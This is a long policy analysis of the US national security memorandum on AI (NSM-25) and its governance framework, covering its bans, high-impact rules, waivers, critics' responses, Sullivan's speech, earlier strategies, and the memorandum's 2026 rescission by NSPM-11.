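The ban on profiling or tracking people for exercising their rights applies only when an agency acts "based solely on" that exercise. Patrick Toomey, deputy director of the ACLU's National Security Project, and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center criticised this wording in Just Security, an online national security law forum that collected reactions to the memorandum, because an agency can nearly always find a second reason. For example, an agency that wanted to follow a protest organiser could also cite a trip abroad or a suspicious contact. The ban on working out someone's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data, such as a face scan, has the same weakness, because it covers only conclusions that rely "solely" on such data.

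Other bans contain exceptions or conditions:

- Agencies may not use AI to detect a person's emotions, "except for a lawful and justified reason". The framework gives the health of consenting government staff as an example, but doesn't limit the exception to it.
- AI may not make the final decision on someone's immigration classification. It may still recommend one to an official.
- AI may not estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the military has rigorously tested it and trained staff oversee the estimates. FedScoop listed casualty estimates among the prohibited uses, but the framework allows them on those terms.
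- Agencies may not circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI without a warning to readers, which makes this more of a labelling rule than a ban.

The framework comes closest to the outright ban the letter's signatories wanted in its treatment of emotion recognition. It does not prohibit mass surveillance, social media monitoring or predictive policing as such. But the signatories had said they would accept heavy restrictions instead of a ban, so for these uses it is fairer to compare their requests with the framework's rules on high-impact AI.

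### High-impact uses and the minimum practices

The framework presumes that a use is high-impact if AI controls or significantly influences certain activities. These include labelling someone a suspected terrorist, deciding immigration status, identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, and running malicious software that could spread by itself. Patel noted that face recognition and social media monitoring are among the activities carried over, with limits, from OMB's guidance.

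The list does not include selecting military targets. A program that proposes targets would probably still qualify under the general definition, although a commander could argue that its suggestion was one input among several rather than a "principal basis" for the strike. If the AI were part of an autonomous weapon, the Pentagon's own directive would apply.

Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin following 12 minimum practices for high-impact AI. Before using a system, an agency has to:

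1. write down the system's purpose, benefits and risks, and show that it suits the task better than the alternatives;
2. check the quality of the data behind it, or get a description from the supplier if the agency can't see the data;
3. test it in realistic conditions;
4. where practicable, have someone who did not help develop it evaluate it; and
5. train the staff who will operate it, including in how it is likely to fail.

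The agency then has to monitor the system, keep humans accountable for decisions, and protect staff who report unsafe or prohibited uses. If the benefits do not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency should not use the system.

These requirements are serious and, as Patel acknowledged, resemble OMB's overall, but they don't guarantee much independence. The evaluator may be the agency's chief AI officer, who also has to promote the use of AI, remove barriers to it and decide on waivers. An official with those duties has reason to approve a system that the agency's leaders want.

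The framework departs most from OMB's approach in its treatment of the people a decision affects. In *Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024), sent to the oversight board on 1 July, the two groups asked whether the memorandum would keep OMB's requirements to consult affected communities and notify people harmed by AI. The framework keeps versions of both for federal employees, service members and people with job offers. For example, if AI contributes to denying an employee a security clearance, the agency must tell the employee, as far as law and policy allow, and offer a human review where practicable.

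A traveller put on a watchlist with the help of AI has no such right. Toomey called the lack of notice and redress "a huge hole". Leaving out notice in every case isn't justified, though officials could reasonably reply that telling a real terrorist about a watchlist entry would defeat its purpose. Toomey accepted that the timing and content of notice could depend on the circumstances. The framework suggests that agencies' oversight officials set up procedures for complaints, but these are of little use to someone who doesn't know that AI was involved.

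OMB's guidance was not a permanent baseline either. According to the ACLU, a later version dropped the express notice of adverse decisions.

### Waivers by chief AI officers

A chief AI officer can waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security.

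The letter's signatories wanted waivers only where they were strictly necessary. The waiver provision on agency operations is looser, since an agency in a hurry could describe a lengthy test as an unacceptable impediment. The officer must consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials", and the word "or" seems to allow a waiver without consulting the civil liberties staff.

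The chief AI officer cannot delegate the decision to grant a waiver, must report it to the department head and the national security adviser within three days, and must review every waiver once a year. A waiver lasts at most a year, but the officer can keep renewing it. CSIS thought the procedure greatly increased chief AI officers' power.

Brianna Rosen, a former NSC official, wrote in Just Security that she was not surprised the executive branch was "not tying its hands", but she objected to the lack of a mandatory outside board to check the waivers. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser to the NSC, proposed that high-impact operations normally go through an interagency review led by the NSC, with a high bar for skipping it. The framework instead lets each agency decide for itself and inform the White House afterwards.

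### Inventories, reports and outside oversight

Each agency must compile a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses, describing their purposes, benefits and risks, and send it to the national security adviser. FedScoop noted that these agencies, unlike civilian ones, do not have to publish their inventories. They must, however, publish a list of any prohibited or high-impact categories they add to the framework's, though parts of the list may be classified. The public might therefore learn that an agency treats voice identification as high-impact without learning which voice identification systems it has.

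The more basic problem, for Patel, was that the public could not tell which programmes fell under the framework and which under OMB's guidance. The need for secrecy explains some of this, since a full list of an intelligence agency's AI tools would help its targets, but it doesn't explain why agencies need not publish even an unclassified version. Publication would not have solved everything, though. The ACLU and the Brennan Center had pointed out in July that congressional auditors had found the Department of Homeland Security's published inventory incomplete.

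Every year, departments must publish the number of waivers granted and still active. Oversight officials must also report annually on their work, and make those reports as public as secrecy rules allow. In *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, experts praised the requirement for unclassified reports. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) that the framework gave few details about what public reports would contain. Patel said she would wait and see, because similar reports in the past had often been "sanitized".

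Deeks correctly objected that the memorandum required no reports to Congress, but Congress does receive some information indirectly through the framework. Privacy and civil liberties officers must describe every waiver, including its scope and justification, in the reports they already submit to congressional committees and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board under a 2007 law. This requirement could be one of the framework's more useful provisions if agencies do not remove most of the detail to protect their sources and methods.

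The framework gives the board no other role and does not mention it by name. It relies on officials inside each agency, who report to the agency's head or deputy head. Patel doubted that this would work. She said the privacy and civil rights offices at Homeland Security had consistently failed to stop abuses such as religious profiling and intelligence reports on journalists, because they had weak powers and little support from the department's leaders.

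### The argument over self-policing

On the day of the release, Toomey said that national security agencies "must not be left to police themselves", according to FedScoop. *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* (Miller, 2024) reported a similar complaint from the Center for Democracy & Technology. The objection is mostly accurate. The national security adviser receives inventories and waivers from every agency, so agencies are not entirely on their own, but the adviser was also supposed to push them to adopt AI faster.

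Other critics were more positive. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science official, summed up the memorandum's restrictions on national security AI as "kind of, maybe", but he found the framework more promising and was encouraged that it banned anything at all. He thought both documents went further than they had to. Rosen welcomed common rules in place of differing agency policies. Even Toomey credited the White House with "commonsense measures" such as better tracking of risk and bias.

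Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, worried instead that the rules could unduly limit useful work, especially as China would not observe American restrictions. He wanted officials to keep reviewing the prohibited and high-impact categories to prevent this.

The officials' argument that clear rules speed up adoption is a decent answer to Pugh, but it hardly addresses the ACLU's complaint, because agencies can break clear rules in secret. Independent inspection would not have made the rules less clear, though it might have slowed some projects.

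### The response from companies

The industry's response was warmer. Jason Oxman, who led the technology trade association the Information Technology Industry Council, praised the memorandum for helping the country use AI for national security. His remarks, as reported by FedScoop, dealt more with the AI Safety Institute and the government's research computing programme than with the safeguards. He also urged policymakers to draw on industry's expertise in carrying out the memorandum.

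OpenAI (2024) called the memorandum "an important step forward" on the day it was released. The company wrote that the framework created the potential for more national security work, and suggested logistics, translation, summarising documents and studying civilian harm. It already worked with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and with USAID, and its policies at the time prohibited using its technology to harm people or develop weapons.

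OpenAI's statement partly supports the officials' theory, since a leading developer said publicly that the rules made it easier to work with the government. But the company had an interest in government contracts and wanted to help set the norms for them, so its statement is better evidence that the rules reassured suppliers than that they would protect the public.

### Whether the letter influenced the rules

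If Sullivan and Reed first saw the letter when EPIC announced it, they had only three days to use it before the proposal was due. But they had another 90 days before Biden signed the memorandum, so the timing doesn't rule out an effect on the final text.

The groups had also made their views known much earlier. In December 2023, Patrick Toomey told a Senate forum that equal protection and due process should be central to the government's uses of AI, including in national security (*Statement of Patrick Toomey*, 2023). On 1 July, the ACLU and the Brennan Center sent the oversight board a comment that made many of the same demands as the letter and warned that the memorandum might create a "two-tiered approach" with weak protections for national security uses.

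The similarities between the letter and the framework are weak evidence of influence, because both drew on OMB's guidance. The drafters left out the demands that went furthest beyond that guidance, such as a bigger role for the oversight board and strict limits on data collection. The ban on emotion recognition is better evidence of influence, but the European Union had just passed a law restricting the same technology in workplaces and schools, so the idea could have come from there instead.

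There is no public evidence that the drafters consulted civil liberties groups on the text, and Section 4.8 did not require them to. In their June conversation, Bitar and Chhabra talked about working with AI companies but did not mention any rights groups. The framework suggests that agencies' oversight officials seek feedback from civil society and affected communities "as appropriate", but only on how agencies use AI once the rules are in place.

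## Sullivan's speech and the claim of a first national strategy

Sullivan presented the memorandum on 24 October 2024 in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington. He called it "our nation's first-ever strategy" for harnessing AI and managing its risks to advance national security. His main worry was that American agencies would adopt AI too slowly, and he argued that safeguards would speed up adoption.

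### The press call and the audience

The White House briefed reporters on the press call of 23 October. They could quote the two speakers only as senior administration officials and publish nothing before 6 a.m. the next day. The moderator named the speakers "for your awareness, not for your reporting", and the transcript omitted their names. The White House promised to send written material under the same embargo after the call, so that newspapers could prepare their stories before Sullivan spoke.

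One of the officials said Sullivan chose this audience because he wanted to address the people who would have to carry out the core of the memorandum, and Sullivan told them they would be doing so "with no time to lose". The university belongs to the Pentagon and teaches officers and civilian officials who are likely to rise to senior posts. DefenseScoop described the audience as "military service members and others", and Sullivan spoke to them as soldiers, diplomats and intelligence officers.

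The audience was a sensible choice. Biden would leave office three months later, in January, whoever won the election, but most of the people in the room would still be in government.

### Eisenhower's doctrine and three features of AI

Sullivan began with General Dwight Eisenhower, who wrote to his fellow commanders a few months after the Second World War to propose a National War College. Its main job would be "to develop doctrine rather than to accept and follow prescribed doctrine". Sullivan credited this idea with much of what followed, including the policy of containing the Soviet Union and the creation of the NSC, and he thought AI called for new doctrine too.

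The quotation was slightly awkward because Sullivan was presenting the officers with a doctrine the White House had already written. He addressed this at the end of the speech by asking them to "constantly update and develop" the doctrine.

Sullivan then said that AI differed from electricity, nuclear weapons, space flight and the internet in the speed of its development, the uncertainty about where it was heading, and the leading role of private companies.

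To illustrate how fast AI was advancing, Sullivan used protein folding, the process that gives a protein the shape that determines how it interacts with other molecules. By his figures, researchers had worked out about 150,000 structures by 2018, some after years of work with microscopes and X-rays. In 2022 Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, released predicted structures for hundreds of millions of proteins. He asked the officers to imagine the same pace in rocketry, stealth or nuclear physics, and said a given military or intelligence application might look fundamentally different in six weeks.

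Protein folding was a triumph for AI, but the problem was unusually favourable. DeepMind trained its system on a huge set of verified protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. A navy has no comparable data for predicting how an enemy fleet will behave.

Sullivan described the disagreement among experts that had made the memorandum so hard to future-proof. Some expected AI to keep progressing at an exponential rate, and others expected progress to stall. Both forecasts give agencies a reason to start using AI soon. If rapid progress continues, an agency that starts late will fall further behind. If progress stalls, every major power will probably end up with similar models, and the advantage will go to whoever applies them best. The forecasts have more divergent implications for what an agency should buy, since a long contract for a current system makes sense only if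 later systems are not much better.

Sullivan's last point was that government money had shaped nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, while companies had driven most of the past decade's progress in AI. He called American innovation the country's "special sauce" and was glad that taxpayers did not have to pay the full cost of training AI. But the government now had to rely on these companies for its lead over China while also protecting competition, privacy and civil rights. Sullivan thought it could manage this "healthy tension" as long as officials were "honest and clear-eyed" about it. He did not say what officials should do when the two aims conflicted, for example if they were worried about the most capable supplier's safety practices.

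### The warning about a wasted lead

Sullivan said that America was building a real advantage in AI, but that rivals could still overtake it by putting AI to use faster, even if their models were worse. He compared this to a sports team that has the best players but loses because it leaves them off the field. He also warned that AI could erode advantages the United States had spent decades building in other areas, such as space and undersea operations.

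The general point is sound, because a model can't help national security if no agency uses it. How pressing the danger was in 2024 depended on how quickly China and others were adopting AI, and Sullivan gave no evidence about that. He may have had evidence he could not share. But Chhabra had said in June that American agencies could only partly see what their foreign counterparts were doing, so the White House may have been guessing.

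### Three lines of effort

The rest of the speech followed the memorandum's three objectives: to secure American leadership in AI, to use AI for national security and to strengthen partnerships abroad.

Under the heading of leadership, Sullivan summarised the provisions on immigration, chips, electricity and espionage, then asked for several things that a memorandum could not provide. He wanted Congress to give more green cards to foreign graduates in science and engineering, and to fund the research promised in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law best known for its subsidies to chip factories. He said that federal spending on non-defence research had fallen significantly that year, while China was raising its science budget by 10 per cent a year.

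Sullivan said the country would risk falling behind without "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of new clean power in the next few years. CSIS compared this with total American generating capacity of about 1,250 gigawatts and noted that the country had not expanded its infrastructure so much in so short a time for many decades. The executive branch could do little of this without new money from Congress, so much of the first part of the speech was an appeal to legislators, although Sullivan reported "strong bipartisan signals of support" from them.

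Sullivan asked more of the officers themselves when he discussed using AI. He wanted agencies to use the most advanced systems "just after they're developed", as many private companies did. This was demanding because it leaves little time for the tests that the framework requires before an agency uses a high-impact system.

He nevertheless called safe and responsible development the "backbone" of the strategy. He argued that other countries would not follow America's lead if people did not trust its systems. He also said safeguards would "actually enable us to move faster", which he admitted was "a little bit counterintuitive". His reasoning was that "uncertainty breeds caution", so people who doubt that a system is safe and reliable are slower to try it. He compared this to the early railways, where safety standards had let trains run faster by increasing "certainty, confidence, and compatibility".

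### China and the spread of AI abroad

The memorandum does not name China, as CSIS pointed out, but Sullivan did so repeatedly. He recalled that Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed in San Francisco almost a year earlier that their governments would discuss the risks of AI. Officials and experts from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 for what Sullivan called a "candid and constructive initial conversation". He thought America should always be willing to hold such talks, to understand the risks better and correct misperceptions. China had also co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations.

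Sullivan reported no agreement from the Geneva talks and immediately added that they had not reduced American concern about China's use of AI for repression and misinformation. CSIS thought the talks had probably covered human control of nuclear weapons. If so, the framework's ban on removing people from nuclear decisions was partly addressed to Beijing, because it put in writing a commitment that the United States also wanted from China.

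Sullivan then previewed "a new global approach to AI diffusion", the spread of AI to other countries. The policy would govern exports of the most advanced chips, while giving other countries broad access to less advanced computing power for uses such as health and farming. It would also help American companies form partnerships abroad and set security standards for them. He promised that later details would give companies "more clarity and predictability" as they planned to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. The Commerce Department issued the resulting rule on 15 January 2025. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the department, now under Trump, announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

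Sullivan closed by telling the officers that he had given them a plan and that they had to "turn it into progress". The White House transcript ends with the applause and leaves out the discussion that was due to follow.

### Do safety rules speed adoption?

Railways are a fair example of safety making a technology faster. A driver who can stop a train quickly can safely run it faster, and the air brake, which George Westinghouse patented in 1869, let the driver brake every carriage at once. But Congress did not require air brakes and automatic couplers until 1893, more than sixty years after the first American passenger railways opened, and many companies had resisted the cost. So the standards Sullivan had in mind did not date from the early days of railways, and the industry did not adopt them simply because they were good for business.

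The comparison fits the framework's testing rules best. An analyst who knows how often a translation program misreads a particular dialect can decide when to rely on it, and will probably use it more than a colleague who doesn't know. Common standards could also help, if agencies accepted each other's test results instead of repeating the tests.

However, many of the framework's rules protect people from systems that work perfectly well. A ban on using AI to track protest organisers, for example, does not make the tracking more reliable. It is justified because the government should not do such tracking, and it would be right even if it slowed agencies down. Sullivan included "refraining from uses that depart from our nation's core values" among the commitments that he said would not slow agencies down, but refraining from a use of AI does not speed its adoption.

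Railways also differ from intelligence agencies in who suffers from their failures. A train crash killed passengers and crew and made the newspapers, so the company had a commercial reason to prevent the next one. If an AI system wrongly helps to put a traveller on a watchlist, the traveller suffers, but the agency may not notice the mistake at all and so can be confident in the system without good reason.

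Sullivan's argument also conflicts with his remark to the officers, earlier in the speech, that the competition was "even more acute" because America's rivals were unlikely to be bound by the same principles. If safeguards speed adoption, rivals without them should adopt AI more slowly, which should make the competition less acute. Sullivan could reply that reliable systems speed adoption while moral limits slow it, and that rivals will test their systems but ignore the moral limits. This is a good reply, but he would be conceding that some safeguards slow adoption.

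The framework concedes it as well, since its drafters would not have allowed waivers for critical operations if safeguards never got in the way.

A more modest version of Sullivan's claim is that agencies hesitate when rules are unclear. The officials on the press call had put it this way, and the history of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons offers some evidence for it. The original 2012 directive required senior officials to review certain weapons before the military developed or used them. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the review, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The Pentagon rewrote the directive in January 2023, adding clarifications, a flow chart and a working group to guide projects through the process. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision had turned an "amorphous" review into one that people could complete.

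This partly supports the officials. Breaking Defense also reported that the new version imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, so it was clearer but not much stricter. The lack of known reviews before 2019 could also mean that few weapons needed one or that the military kept the reviews secret. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the 2012 process, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems.

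Three years before the speech, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress had set up, made a similar but more careful argument. Its *Final Report* said that if AI systems often failed, "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them", and neither Congress nor the public would support them. It concluded that the government needed "justified confidence" in its systems. The word "justified" ties adoption to evidence that a system works, and the report did not promise that safeguards would never slow anyone down.

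The Pentagon had earlier acted as though waiting for rules would slow it down. In February 2019 its chief information officer, Dana Deasy, said that adopting AI was too urgent to wait for an advisory board to draft ethical principles (FedScoop, *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence*, 2019). In comments on the Pentagon's plans published by the National Security Institute (2019), the technology executive Bryson Bort saw a "diametric tension" between working slowly through ethical questions and adopting transformative technology. His example was Project Maven, which used AI to analyse surveillance video. Google had stopped working on it after its employees protested.

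Maven could also support Sullivan's argument, since clear limits on the use of AI might have reassured Google's employees and kept the company on the project. But Deasy and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had led Maven, told reporters that Google was an exception and that most companies were enthusiastic about working with the Pentagon. Deasy said he had seen "no evidence" that the department was missing out on anything.

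Sullivan therefore has a reasonable case for testing and clear rules. But he was wrong to extend it to safeguards in general, and doing so let him avoid saying how much speed the government should give up to protect people's rights.

### The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies before 2024

White House officials often used the phrase "first-ever". Sullivan used it four times in the speech, to describe the strategy, the framework, a G7 code of conduct and the UN resolution. On the press call, an official referred to "President Biden's first-ever executive order" on AI. That may have meant only that the order was Biden's first, since Trump had issued an executive order on AI in February 2019.

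News organisations repeated the claim about the strategy without checking it. *US unveils national security plan to step up use of AI* (2024), an Agence France-Presse report published by The Jakarta Post, described the memorandum in its own words as "the first such strategy" to counter rivals such as China.

The Defense Department already had its own AI strategy, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan had approved in June 2018, more than six years before Sullivan's speech. The full text was classified, but the department published a summary on 12 February 2019, subtitled "Harnessing AI to Advance Our Security and Prosperity". Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) highlighted the summary's stark language about a "destabilizing" threat from China, a country that Trump's executive order of the day before had not named.

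Much of the summary resembles Sullivan's speech. The Department of Defense wanted to adopt AI faster, train and recruit specialists, work with commercial companies, and lead the world in military ethics and AI safety. Its officials warned that failing to adopt AI would leave the country with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people". Although the strategy had some force inside the Pentagon, where a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had to vet any AI project costing more than $15 million, it applied only to that department.

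Directive 3000.09 also applies only to that department. It is much narrower, with rules for one dangerous use of AI, and was never meant as a strategy. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it, unless an exemption applies, as it does for some defensive systems. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber tools, unarmed drones or AI in intelligence analysis.

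The intelligence agencies published their own strategy, *The AIM Initiative*, on 16 January 2019, with forewords by Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, and his deputy Susan Gordon. AIM stands for "augmenting intelligence using machines". The agencies were collecting far more data than their staff could examine, and *The AIM Initiative* cites an estimate that they would need over eight million imagery analysts by 2037 to keep up. They planned to buy the best commercial tools, share data and trained models with each other, and pay for research that companies had little reason to do. *The AIM Initiative* already covered two of Sullivan's themes, the dominance of private investment and the ambitions of Russia and China.

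According to C4ISRNET's *How the intel community could use machines and AI* (2019), the strategy was meant to guide 17 agencies. All of them belong to the intelligence community, and the Director of National Intelligence had no power to extend the strategy to the rest of the government.

In July 2020 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) added a set of ethical principles and a framework for applying them. John Ratcliffe, then the director, had recently approved both, according to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020). The framework, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), consists mostly of questions for staff to consider, such as whether they could reach the same goal at lower risk without AI. Its introduction describes it as a guide and "not a checklist", and it has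 no equivalent of the bans or mandatory practices in Biden's framework.

The Secretary of Defense had adopted five ethical principles for military AI that February. By the middle of 2020, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies each had one document that urged them to use AI and another about using it responsibly. These documents covered most of the people Sullivan was addressing. But there was no single policy for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and the parts of the State, Justice and Homeland Security departments outside the intelligence community.

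### Trump's 2019 memorandum and the commission's report

Trump's two directives of 11 February 2019 are the most serious problem for Sullivan's claim. One was Executive Order 13859, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In it Trump announced "a coordinated Federal Government strategy" called the American AI Initiative, which dealt mainly with research budgets, access to data and computing power, technical standards and training. The order lists national security among its aims but contains almost nothing on how soldiers or spies should use AI. It applied to agencies that a White House committee selected.

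The other directive was a national security presidential memorandum titled "Protecting the United States Advantage in Artificial Intelligence and Related Critical Technologies". The White House did not publish it, and most of what is publicly known about it comes from references in the order. The national security adviser had 120 days, until 11 June 2019, to organise an action plan to protect the American lead in AI from competitors and adversaries and deliver it to Trump. The plan could be classified in full. Once Trump approved it, every agency that received the memorandum had to carry it out "for all AI-related activities".

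This looks a lot like NSM-25. A president signed a directive on AI and national security, put his national security adviser in charge of the work, and made the result binding on a group of agencies. The public does not know which agencies those were or whether Trump ever approved a plan.

The 2019 memorandum also undermines a more cautious version of Sullivan's claim. *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* (McKenzie, 2024) called Biden's document the "first-ever national security memorandum" on AI, which is a claim about a type of document rather than about what counts as a strategy. But Biden had only renamed Trump's series, so his memorandum was the first on AI under the new name and at least the second of its type.

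Sullivan's best defence is that Trump's memorandum was about protecting American technology. Its title and the order's description of it both suggest a plan to stop rivals from acquiring that technology, which would cover part of what NSM-25 did for AI companies but little of what it did for agencies. Sullivan could presumably have read the 2019 text and may have known that it was not a strategy for using AI, but people outside the government cannot check this.

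The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) gave Sullivan some support, although its own report could also be called the first strategy. Congress created the commission in the defence authorisation act for the 2019 fiscal year. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, was his deputy. The 15 commissioners released their report in March 2021 and called it "an integrated national strategy". Its 16 chapters covered subjects including autonomous weapons, intelligence, immigration, chips and alliances, and it came with draft laws and executive orders.

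The commission covered as wide a range of issues as the memorandum, but the commission's task, according to the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, was to make recommendations to the President and Congress. Congress had already enacted some of its earlier proposals, but neither Congress nor the President had to accept the rest. CNAS's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) welcomed the report as an "opening salvo" in an effort to create a national technology strategy, which implies that the strategy was still to come.

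*A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the NSCAI's report, said, "Nowhere can one find a strategy coupled with the organization and resources" to win the competition in AI. It mentioned Trump's executive order in a footnote but still concluded that the country lacked a comprehensive plan for the whole government.

This is useful evidence for Sullivan's claim, with two reservations. The commissioners were arguing for their own plan, so they had a reason to find the existing ones inadequate. They also set a standard that Biden's memorandum may not have met. If Trump's strategy did not count because it lacked resources, Biden's was open to a similar objection, since a president cannot appropriate money and Sullivan used the same speech to ask Congress to fund what the memorandum required.

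### In what sense the strategy was the first

Sullivan described the memorandum as a plan for both "harnessing the power and managing the risks of AI" in national security. The table compares how the documents addressed these two goals and whom they bound.

| Document | Using AI for national security | Managing its risks | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | No | Yes, for weapons | Defense Department |
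| Defense Department strategy (2018) | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Defense Department |
| *The AIM Initiative* (2019) | Yes | Partly, mainly reliability and deception by adversaries | Intelligence agencies |
| Executive Order 13859 (2019) | Slightly | Partly, through standards and public trust | Agencies chosen by a White House committee |
| Trump's unpublished memorandum (2019) | Unknown | Unknown, apart from threats to the American lead | Its recipients, who are not publicly known |
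| Intelligence ethics principles and framework (2020) | No | Yes, as guidance | Intelligence agencies |
| NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | Yes | Yes | National security agencies across the government |

Among public documents, only NSM-25 covers both AI and national security and carries a president's authority over all the national security agencies. Sullivan was right in that sense, but not if he meant that nobody in the government had written a strategy for AI and national security before, because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies both had. Biden was also not the first president to sign a national security directive on AI. CSIS called the memorandum "by far the most comprehensive articulation yet" of American policy on the subject, which is much easier to defend than the claim that it was the first strategy.

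Sullivan also claimed in the speech that the framework was the first "government-wide" set of commitments on managing AI's risks in national security. This claim attracted less notice but is better supported, since each of the known earlier rules applied only to the Pentagon or only to the intelligence community.

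## Whether the memorandum outlived the order that required it

NSM-25 outlived the order by 501 days. Trump had promised to revoke the order and did so on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The memorandum, which Biden had signed 88 days earlier, stayed formally in force until Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026.

### Why revoking the order did not cancel the memorandum

Sullivan and Reed produced the memorandum because Section 4.8 of the order required it, but Biden signed it on his own authority over his agencies, so it was a separate directive. Under a 2000 Office of Legal Counsel opinion, it would last until it expired by its own terms or a president acted to change it. Biden set no expiry date and required some yearly reports for "at least the next 5 years".

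The memorandum relied on the order for some details. It used the order's definitions and required a new committee on AI talent to send a representative to a hiring task force that the order had created. The task force lost its legal basis two days before the committee was due to be set up. The definitions were less of a problem, since officials could still look them up and the main one, of AI itself, comes from a statute.

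The drafters wanted the framework to stay as consistent as possible with OMB's guidance "and any successor OMB policies", so a later administration could rewrite the civilian rules without leaving the framework tied to outdated ones.

Shaw (2025) explained in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump could rescind all or part of the memorandum without asking Congress, by issuing a new memorandum or an executive order. Trump could also informally tell agencies to stop carrying out parts of it.

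### The revocation and the reviews of 2025

Trump's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110 but not NSM-25 or any other document in the NSM series. Trump instead told his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum Biden had issued "for harm to national security, domestic resilience, and American values" and to recommend within 45 days, by 6 March, which ones to rescind.

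Three days later, Trump ordered a second review in Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register (2025) printed on 31 January. His advisers on science, AI and national security had to examine all policies, directives and other actions "taken pursuant to" the revoked order. NSM-25 fits that description because its first sentence ties it to Section 4.8.

However, the order told agency heads only to suspend, revise or rescind "agency actions" that conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI. No agency head could rescind a president's memorandum. The order named just two documents for revision, OMB's guidance M-24-10 and its companion on buying AI, M-24-18. OMB had 60 days to revise them and replaced both on 3 April, about ten days late.

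On 14 March, in the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025), Trump revoked 18 more of Biden's actions. This time he included two national security memoranda, NSM-3 on the foreign policy and national security workforce and NSM-18 on arms exports, but not NSM-25. The order came about a week after his adviser's recommendations were due. Those recommendations are not public. The adviser may have recommended keeping NSM-25, or may not have decided.

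According to Brianna Rosen, host of Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, the memorandum was "still in place" in April. Her guest Joshua Geltzer, the NSC's legal adviser under Biden, presumed that the review covered the memorandum and described national security policy on AI as in "wait and see mode". No public decision on NSM-25 is known between that conversation and June 2026.

Shaw had suggested in January that Trump might keep much of the memorandum because, unlike the order, it put no mandatory duties on private companies, and because its provisions on foreign spying suited his approach to China. Shaw expected the passages on bias and discrimination to be dropped first, but they lasted as long as the rest.

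Trump's officials rewrote the civilian rules within eleven weeks of the revocation, but the national security rules, which civil liberties groups had considered weaker, formally stayed as Biden had left them. The new OMB guidance also excluded national security systems, so the framework still filled the gap that Section 4.8 had been written to address.

Agencies may not have followed the memorandum closely. As Shaw had pointed out, Trump could have privately told them to ignore parts of it. Executive Order 14179 also instructed agency heads to grant "all available exemptions" from any policy they could not change immediately, and the framework's waivers might have qualified as exemptions.

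### What NSPM-11 rescinded

News reports differed on what NSPM-11 did. FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* said it revoked "certain provisions" from the Biden administration, while The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* said it replaced NSM-25.

NSPM-11 rescinded the whole memorandum. According to the text the White House published, it "hereby rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance", and it lists no sections to cancel or keep. The White House fact sheet uses the same verbs.

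NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but its phrase "associated guidance" almost certainly covers it. Biden's memorandum refers to "the associated framework", and the two documents came out together. The classified annex was part of NSM-25, so NSPM-11 rescinded it too. Trump ordered a new one within 90 days.

Guidance that individual departments had written under NSM-25 could also count as "associated", so its status is less clear. But NSPM-11 separately directs agencies to update "all relevant policies and guidance" once the new rules are out, which makes more sense if departments' existing guidance stayed in force until then.

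The rescission took effect on 5 June, but the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the director of OMB had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems. Until that policy appeared, the government had no common list of prohibited uses or minimum practices for such systems. Agencies still had to obey the law and their own policies, including the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which NSPM-11 ordered the department to update by the same deadline. Biden had left a similar gap before he signed NSM-25.

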